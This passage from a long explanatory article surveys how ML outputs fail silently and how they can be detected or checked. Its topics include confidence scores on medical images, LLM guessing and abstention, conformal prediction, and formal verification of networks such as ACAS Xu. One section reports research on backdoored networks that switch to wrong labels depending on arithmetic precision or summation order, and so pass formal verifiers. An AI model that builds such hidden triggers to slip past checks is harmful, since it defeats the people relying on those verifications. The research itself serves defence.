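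A wrong output may also have no score to check. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) computes an uncertainty score for each organ that a model outlines in a scan. If the model misses an organ entirely, there is no outline to score, and the paper counts the case separately as an undetectable failure.

**Distance from the training data.** A third kind of detector compares the network's internal representation of an input with those of the training examples, and flags the input if even the nearest are far away. This can catch strange inputs that top probability can miss, but it doesn't help when the input looks ordinary and the output is wrong. Bungert and colleagues found malignant skin lesions from a new clinic that were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data. The network placed them deep among the benign examples. A lesion in a scanner's null space is an even clearer case, because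 it doesn't change the input at all.

Distance can also raise false alarms. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* points out that the internal description can shift in directions the classifier ignores, so a clear statistical change is harmless. Conversely, the output probabilities can stay nearly the same during a change that later causes failures in a subgroup of patients.

**Agreement among repeated samples.** Language models usually draw their words at random, so asking the same question several times can show how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the score −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers that all name Paris in different words score 0, and ten answers that name five cities twice each score ln 5, or about 1.6. A high score suggests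 that the model is picking answers arbitrarily. If the model repeats the same mistake every time, the score is 0, just as it would be if every answer were right.

An experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an idea of how common repeated mistakes are. They asked four models 4,326 short factual questions. In a second round, each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares below are calculated from the paper's scores, so they may be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

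| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| with consistency check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| with consistency check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| with consistency check | 36% | 15% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| with consistency check | 34% | 20% | 46% | 37% |

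The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models but only about one third for Claude Opus 4.5. One possible reason is that Claude already declined a third of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been ones it tended to repeat. Some wrong answers may also have survived because a model misjudged whether its two answers agreed. The experiment used default settings and was not a controlled comparison of the four models.

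### A benchmark of silent failures in medical images

Bungert and colleagues carried out the first broad comparison of confidence scores on medical images in 2023. They trained classifiers for four tasks: recognising diseases in chest X-rays, telling benign from malignant skin lesions, classifying microscope images of cells, and telling benign from malignant lung nodules in CT scans. They then tested the classifiers on ordinary images and on three kinds of distribution shift:

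- Corruption shifts changed the brightness of the images, blurred or distorted them, or added noise.
- Acquisition shifts used images from a clinic, collection or laboratory batch that the researchers had left out of the training data.
- Manifestation shifts used unfamiliar forms of a disease, such as lung nodules with spiky edges.

The study compared nine confidence scores. Two came directly from the classifier's probabilities and three from Monte Carlo dropout. The others included scores from ConfidNet, a separate network that predicts whether the classifier is right, and from methods that train the classifier to abstain.

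Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate among the remaining outputs as the least confident ones are discarded one at a time. With a useless confidence score, the AURC equals the classifier's plain error rate. Each cell below gives the AURC in per cent for top probability, followed by the best result from any of the other eight scores.

| Task | Ordinary images | Corruption | Acquisition | Manifestation |
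|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 / 14.4 | 18.6 / 17.9 | 23.1 / 22.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 49.3 / 45.5 |
| Cell images | 13.3 / 7.5 | 55.6 / 54.3 | 32.4 / 31.8 | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 / 4.0 | 8.2 / 7.1 | not tested | 12.1 / 11.5 |

None of the scores reliably prevented silent failures. On unfamiliar types of skin lesion, the system did about as badly as a coin toss, even when averaged over increasingly strict thresholds. Even the best of the other scores, which an operator could not identify in advance, usually helped little. Top probability averaged over dropout runs performed best overall. The more elaborate methods often failed to beat plain top probability, even under the conditions they were proposed for.

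The scores were also inconsistent. One beat all the others on data from one new skin clinic but did poorly on data from another. Dropout made detection worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. A score's performance on one shift is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another shift of the same kind.

However, AURC can be high because the confidence score is poor or because the classifier makes many mistakes. The table therefore shows that the combined systems were unreliable, but not how much of this was due to the scores. Shin and Kim avoid this problem by subtracting the AURC that a perfect ranking would achieve with the same classifier.

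### Newer benchmarks

Recent results still don't agree on a best detector. *SpatialUQ* (2026) compared 14 methods on 25,596 chest X-rays. It measured how often each method gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 50% is chance. Monte Carlo dropout, the winner in 2023, scored 54%. A distance method and the paper's own method each scored 78%, and a combination of several signals scored 87%. But the paper defined failures as the quarter of images whose predicted probabilities were furthest from the truth, so it didn't test how well the methods find wrong labels.

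In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues tested 24 methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs on 14 medical datasets. The inputs ranged from slightly unusual, such as smoke in a surgical camera's view, to completely unrelated, such as eye operations shown to a classifier of gallbladder instruments. They concluded that the methods that work best on everyday photographs are likely to be a poor choice for medical images. The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* reports that there are no effective methods yet for detecting distribution shift in heart, brain and other body signals.

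Recognising unfamiliar inputs is also a different task from recognising wrong outputs. Shin and Kim report that distance methods consistently do worse than top probability at finding a classifier's mistakes. They argue that top probability already captures most of what these methods measure. Their own detector measures distance only in directions the classifier mostly ignores, and only from training images with the predicted label. Combined with top probability, it did as well or better in 382 of 385 test conditions. The gains were largest on unusual photographs and small on ordinary images (0.08 and 0.42 percentage points for two versions of the same network). *ShiftGuard* (2026) added a simpler distance measure to confidence and found no benefit on ordinary images.

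The most encouraging results come from segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that measuring how well the outlines from an ensemble overlap worked best. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested a refined version on a model already in use at a cancer centre. This version measures how closely the outlines from five networks agree along the liver's surface. The researchers had set the alarm thresholds on 400 other patients. Three medical readers judged whether each outline needed major corrections.

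| Score | Failures caught, internal scans | False alarms | Failures caught, external scans | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Top probability with temperature scaling | 2 of 13 | 4% | 1 of 5 | 17% |
| Variation across five networks | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Agreement along the surface | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |

The model already ran all five networks for every scan, so the check added little computation. It caught all 18 failures, but so small a sample is weak evidence of its reliability. Bennett and colleagues report a 95% interval of 100% to 100% for the share of failures caught, because they resampled their own data, and resampling data without misses can never produce a miss. A direct calculation shows that catching 18 out of 18 failures is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 15%.

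Detection also requires people to check the flagged scans. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), flagging about 35 of every 100 scans caught about 92% of failed outlines of the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain. Of those 35 scans, roughly 15 were real failures and 20 were false alarms.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the outputs of any model into intervals with a guaranteed interval coverage. In its simplest form, it works like this:

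1. Set aside n examples with known answers that the model did not train on, and calculate the size of the model's error on each.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and find the error that ranks ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
3. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the right answer. This 90% coverage holds for any model and any data distribution, although a bad model gets wide intervals.

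The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. If the intervals cover 98% of cases in a group that makes up nine tenths of patients and only 18% in the remaining tenth, overall coverage is 90%, which still meets the guarantee. Developers can run the procedure separately for each group they can identify, if they have enough examples from each. The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because the new error is then no longer equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking.

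Ideally, the intervals would have 90% coverage for every individual input. Vladimir Vovk proved, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Their argument applies to continuous inputs. Let x be an input that is not among the examples, and suppose the correct answers in a tiny region around x were changed to some distant value v. If the region is small enough, the examples almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method would receive the same data and return the same interval. A method that guarantees coverage for every possible source of data must therefore include v in that interval. Since v could be anything, the interval must be infinitely long on average. Berner and colleagues used much the same idea when they hid a narrow peak between samples.

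Similar methods can guarantee a maximum error rate among answers, but they need a lot of labelled data. If a system answers 200 test inputs, it can make at most 4 errors (2%) for its developers to be 95% confident that its error rate among answers is below 5%. Trying several thresholds on the same inputs makes this limit stricter. In the *ShiftGuard* experiments, a score that combined three signals could not meet a 5% target with 250 labelled images.

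### Why language models guess

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed a two-part explanation for why language models give confident wrong answers instead of abstaining.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, like spelling, follow patterns, but others, like birthdays, do not. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once. By a classic estimate of Alan Turing's, there is then about a 20% chance that the next birthday to come up is one the text never mentioned. A model that names a date for such a person will nearly always be wrong, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that imitates the text well must therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always says "I don't know" avoids these errors but no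 longer imitates the text.

The second part concerns later training and testing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the rule above with t = 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On the factual questions in the consistency experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The consistency check lowered accuracy for all four models in the table, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not adopt it.

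Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. When they did this, the consistency check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. In a summary for OpenAI, they argue that such errors are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. They add that accuracy will still never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

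There are several objections to this account. It fits arbitrary facts best. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier framework it builds on counts any statement that can occur in the training documents as a "fact", so a popular misconception would count as one. Even for arbitrary facts, rarity doesn't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models often invent references even though books and articles tend to be mentioned many times, and they suggest that the way networks store information may be the cause.

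The evidence for the second part is also indirect. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a method that reduces errors, but it doesn't show that such scores caused the models to guess. Stating the penalty did not stop the guessing. With a penalty of 3, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so more than a quarter of their answers were wrong, even though the instructions favoured answering only when at least 75% sure. Changing the incentives during training might work better, but a model also needs a confidence estimate that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also acknowledges that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question.

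### Measurements of guessing and abstention

Models with equal knowledge can have very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama was wrong on 30% and abstained on the rest, while Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and hardly ever abstained. Among the questions each model answered, the error rate was about 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma. The drawback of abstaining is that it leaves questions unanswered, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of them.

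*PhantomBench* (2026) asked six older open models about terms for things that do not exist. When asked directly whether the thing existed, the models wrongly treated it as real 16.2% of the time. When asked what the term meant, they made up an answer 33.4% of the time. The models could often recognise an invented term but failed to use that knowledge when a question assumed the term was real. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

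Newer models still guess when they could abstain. The blog Live in the Future gives second-hand results for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share recorded on the test at the time. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. That would make up to about 38% of all its responses wrong.

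In programming, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. The five models tested invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, and the best of them did no better than the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of responses containing one, 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.5% of the requests. Among the requests it answered, about 3.1% of responses contained an invented package.

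## Can an output be proved or checked to be right?

A confidence score only estimates how likely an output is to be right, but for some tasks people can get a proof. Formal verification proves, before a model goes into use, that it has a certain property on every input in a stated set. This requires a mathematical statement of the property and a proof that applies to the program that actually runs. The alternative is to check each output as it arrives. This works even if nobody understands the model, but it is practical only when an answer is easier to check than to find.

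### A table too large for an aircraft

The best-studied case of formal verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system picks one of five advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) based on the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, their vertical separation, and its own previous advisory. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million situations and stored the scores in a table.

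Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this table was too large for older aircraft computers, which can hold perhaps 120 megabytes. It took up hundreds of gigabytes at first, and more than two gigabytes after the designers thinned it out. Certifying new computers is slow and expensive. A neural network trained to reproduce the table's scores needed only 2.4 megabytes.

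Since the table lists the wanted output for every situation on its grid, Julian and colleagues could count the network's disagreements instead of estimating them from a sample. The network preferred a different advisory in 2.02% of situations, or about 2.4 million. Disagreements had several causes:

- **Near-ties.** If two advisories have almost the same score, a small error changes which one is best. With an ordinary measure of error in training, the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Penalising errors that could change the order of the scores raised this to 90–94%.
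- **Sudden jumps.** In one region, the table lowers the score of "clear of conflict" by a fixed penalty, so that alerts do not end too early. The score drops from about 0 to −15 or less at the edge of this region. A ReLU network computes a continuous function and blurs the edge. Julian and colleagues eventually trained the network without the penalty and added it to the output afterwards.
- **Situations between grid points.** The table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, while the network's scores change smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the network raised the alert seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision.

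The last case shows that a disagreement with the table is not always a mistake. The table only approximates safe flying, so the network can depart from it and do better. The final version used 45 small networks for speed. In 10 million simulated encounters, it had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table, but it reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

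A later comparison, by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, was less favourable. It tested five of the 45 networks against the researchers' own tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of situations where the right advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those that called for a turn. Most situations need no turn, so the lower agreement on turns would have little effect on an overall average. The tables contain about 450 million situations, so they are probably not the version the networks were trained on, which may explain part of the disagreement.

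Boniol and colleagues avoid the approximation by converting each table into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts are merged. A better question order, found by software, cut one diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. Each diagram gives exactly the same advisory as its table in every situation, but it stores only the best advisory and not the scores. The system of Julian and colleagues needs those scores when an aircraft's position is uncertain or there are several intruders to avoid.

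### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Simulations cannot cover every input to a continuous function, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of the 45 networks. Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that violates the property. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds for all inputs in the stated set.

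| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Consistent advice within a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
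| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time |
| After "weak left" with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The last counterexample was an input on which the network and the table disagreed. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Proofs of the first property alone took a total of about four and a half days of computing, although each network had only 300 hidden units.

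### Following bounds through two neurons

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The output y is the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1. It follows that h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.
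2. Adding these ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1, which can't happen.
3. One remedy is to split the problem. If x is at least 0, then h₂ = 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and y again lies between 0 and 1. The property holds in both cases, so it always holds.

Splitting every unit this way can produce 2^n cases for n units, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. In practice, many units need no splitting. If x were known to lie between 0.2 and 1, the first unit would always be on and the second always off. Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

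Newer verifiers also use linear bounds, which keep track of how each unit depends on the input. On the range from −1 to 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and this proves the property without any splitting.

### What current verifiers can handle

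*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual comparison of these programs, which that year covered seven verifiers and 25 sets of problems. The problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, along with image classifiers and networks for text. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics chips. It supports many designs that Reluplex could not handle, including transformers, the type of network behind language models. Even with a supported design, a proof about a large network may not finish in time, and each set of problems had a total limit of six hours. Another entrant, NNV, can use conformal prediction for larger networks, but this gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

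The scoring discourages silent errors by the verifiers themselves. A right verdict earns 10 points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The organisers usually don't know the right verdicts in advance. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. There is no such simple test for a claim that no counterexample exists, so if every verifier wrongly reported that a property held, comparing their verdicts would not reveal the error.

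### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

A verifier is sound if every property it claims to have proved holds. Most proofs concern the network as a mathematical function on exact numbers, but computers round those numbers. Many verifiers also round in their calculations. Katz and colleagues measured the rounding error that built up in their verifier, Reluplex, and restarted parts of the calculation when the error grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

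Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a proof. They used two small image classifiers and a verifier called MIPVerify, which tries to prove that no small change to an image alters its label. Their attack had three steps:

1. They took an image for which the verifier claimed such a proof and dimmed it until the claim only just held. Dimming it by another ten-millionth would have made the verifier withdraw the claim.
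2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label.
3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that reduced the remaining margin, until rounding errors pushed the image across the boundary.

The attack was run on 64 images with five ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, it produced an image whose existence the verifier had ruled out. The least accurate arithmetic method accounted for 32 of the 82.

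Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so their result does not mean that a quarter of all such proofs are wrong. A second verifier, CROWN, uses looser bounds and did not certify any of the dimmed images. It wrongly certified an image only when given a specially constructed network.

Someone who supplies the network can do much more damage. Zombori and colleagues built a network in 2021 that caused numerical errors inside the verifier's own solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and exploited the machine on which the network runs. Their simplest trick uses the sum

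2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

Computed from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives the correct answer, 1, in 64-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit format cannot store 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24, so the answer there is 0. A unit that calculates this sum can therefore detect which format the machine uses. Szász and colleagues connected such a unit to a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that makes it give wrong labels. One of their networks classified handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

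Other backdoors responded to the order in which the machine added numbers. This order could depend on the batch size, as in the language-model services described earlier. On one graphics chip, a network was right 0.11% of the time on single images and 98.11% of the time on batches of ten. Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the networks, in a total of ten set-ups. All eight were designed to be sound in exact arithmetic.

 

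| What triggers the backdoor | Set-ups that found it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

The hardest version did not trigger in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so a verifier that misses it has failed only if verifiers should cover every possible order. The precision backdoor did trigger, and every verifier missed it.

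A developer who trusts the network needs to worry about rounding mainly when two scores are nearly equal. But if someone accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it, the proof may be worthless.

### Proposed repairs

Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin cannot guarantee that a proved property holds, because a network can magnify a tiny rounding error by any factor. A property proved for changes of up to 0.1 could still fail even if it is claimed only up to 0.09999. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would be slow, and the proof would still apply only to a network that also ran on exact arithmetic.

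A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds contain the exact result, but may not contain the result from a machine that adds the numbers in a different order. The method works if the machine always uses one known order and the verifier follows it. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks in general.

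Another repair is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot accumulate. If the network's design ensures that every exact result is a multiple of 0.01, and the machine's error is always below 0.005, then rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. Jia and Rinard point out that verifiers for binarised networks, an extreme form of this idea, can be sound and also settle every case. Researchers have studied the training of such networks much less. None of these repairs covers a defective chip, which may not carry out the verified steps.

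### A proof covers only what someone specified

The 35 counterexamples in the Reluplex table did not all lead to repairs. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so the property had been a poor description of what they wanted.

The more dangerous mistake is to assume that a system works because a proof about it succeeded. Reluplex proved that certain networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead within the stated ranges. The proof doesn't show that the turn they output avoids a collision, or that the sensors report the intruder's position correctly.

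A proof about an image classifier can also hold when the classifier's output is wrong. Verifiers usually prove robustness, which means that every image close to a given one gets the same label. If a network labels an image of a malignant lesion "benign" and gives all nearby images the same label, a verifier can prove that the network is robust around that image, even though the label is wrong. The verifier can't check the label itself, because nobody can write an exact formula for which images show a malignant lesion.

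### Programs that check an answer

Checking a single output can be much easier than proving something about the model. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave the idea a precise form in the late 1980s. Let P be a program that is supposed to compute a function g. A program checker receives an input x and the output P(x), and may also run P on other inputs. For any chosen number k, it must meet two conditions:

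- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also run faster than P, not counting its calls to P, so it can't repeat the calculation, perhaps with the same bug.

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how this is possible. Suppose a program multiplies two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns C. The checker picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they are equal. Take

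A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3], C = [4 6; 10 13],

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry of C should be 12.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Reject |

If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. With the other random digits of r fixed, changing digit j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr, so at least one of the two values makes that entry non-zero and exposes the error. One round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 2^(−k).

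Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications. Each round of the test takes about 3 × 10^8, so 20 rounds take less than a hundredth of the work, and they miss a wrong product less than once in a million times.

This guarantee holds for every input, including one chosen by an attacker, because the only chance involved is in the checker's own random digits. A confidence score or a conformal interval, by contrast, depends on the inputs resembling earlier ones. The guarantee requires exact arithmetic, for instance with whole numbers. If the machine rounds, A(Br) and Cr may differ slightly even when C is as accurate as possible, so the checker has to allow some difference, and small errors can then get through.

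Some problems have no such checker. Bastounis and colleagues proved that for some optimisation problems with inexact inputs, no program can always tell whether a solver's answer is right.

### Models that prove their own answers

A checker can do more if the program that found the answer helps to justify it. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover answers questions to convince a checker with limited computing time that a claim is true. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the two standard requirements. The checker must almost always accept a true claim if the prover follows the rules (completeness), and almost always reject a false one whatever the prover does (soundness). The claim can be that a function g has the value y for input x. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) uses such proofs for matrix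 problems, and its checker never rejects a right answer if the prover follows the rules.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers makes a simple example with a single message. Suppose a model claims that the answer for 84 and 30 is 6, and adds the equation

6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84.

The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both also divides the right-hand side of the equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. If the model had claimed 3, it could not have given a true equation of this form, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

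Amit and colleagues (2025) train "self-proving models". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these as using a fixed, human-written checker that questions the trained model about each answer. The checker's soundness does not depend on the training. Poor training makes the model fail the check more often, which lowers the answer rate, but it does not make wrong answers silent.

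*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers a human checker, who may make mistakes. This weakens the guarantee considerably. Each round of Freivalds' test uses new random digits, so the rounds are independent. A person who reads a misleading argument 20 times may miss the same flaw every time, so the chance of error does not halve with each reading.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematical proofs suit this approach because finding one can take years, while checking its steps is routine. A fairly small program can check a proof written in Lean, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

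When a proof has no formal version, checking it depends on experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five of the attempts were likely to be right, but concluded that one OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

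In August, OpenAI released ten more results, this time with a Lean proof for each. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

The October 6 release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and was only partly formalised. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, which may not measure the same thing as the Lean figure.

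Errors came to light within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that affected the other two, and revised 14 more. A formal check catches this kind of mistake if the formal proof follows the written argument. These corrections are not a reliable measure of the error rate, because nobody had examined most of the manuscripts closely by then.

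Reading the rest will be slow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician reports that a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a high-profile result, and the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". The reply is weak evidence about whether the result is correct, because a language model's assessment of a proof can also be silently wrong.

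A successful Lean check leaves people less to examine, but they still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, for example, so a theorem that contains a division may differ from the statement a mathematician has in mind. The written proof may also use a different argument from the formal one, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes material. The check also doesn't show that a result is new or important.

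### Tasks with and without a cheap check

How easily people can check an output depends on the task more than on the model:

| Output | Available check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | Freivalds' test | Almost nothing, in exact arithmetic |
| Factors of a large number | Multiply them | Whether the factors can be split further |
| Counterexample to a network's property | Run the network on it | Whether the property was worth having |
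| Formal proof | Run Lean | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Computer program | Run tests | Behaviour on untested inputs |
| Weather forecast | Wait for the weather | Everything, until it is too late to act |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Biopsy, another scan or follow-up | Depends on the further test |

For the mathematical tasks, the input determines the right answer, so a checker needs only the input, the output and perhaps a proof. A medical scan may not determine whether a diagnosis is right, and then no checker can confirm the diagnosis from the scan alone. Forecasts have the same problem because present measurements may be compatible with more than one future. Checking a diagnosis or a forecast requires new information, such as a tissue sample or the next day's weather.

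## What happens when people rely on outputs that carry no warning?

When an output can't be checked easily, the person who receives it has to judge whether it is right. Users know to look more closely after a crash or a warning. A silent wrong output gives no such cue, so users can find it only by examining outputs that look fine, nearly all of which are right.

In the example of 1,000,000 uses, 989,110 outputs come without an alarm and 100 of them are wrong, or about one in 9,900. A reviewer who spends a minute on each would encounter one error every 165 working hours, or about one a month. Few people stay alert when errors are that rare. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, miss it more often when it is rare. Halving the number of errors doubles the time between them, so a better model makes the reviewer's job harder in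 this respect.

### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose reviewers look at every output that has no alarm. The number of silent errors that get past them depends on the share they catch:

| Share caught by each reviewer | Errors left after one reviewer | Errors left after two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 4 |

The last column is too optimistic if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Working alone, each would still catch 50 of the 100. But the first reviewer leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, and after the second reviewer about 41 errors remain, compared with 25 if the reviewers' misses were independent.

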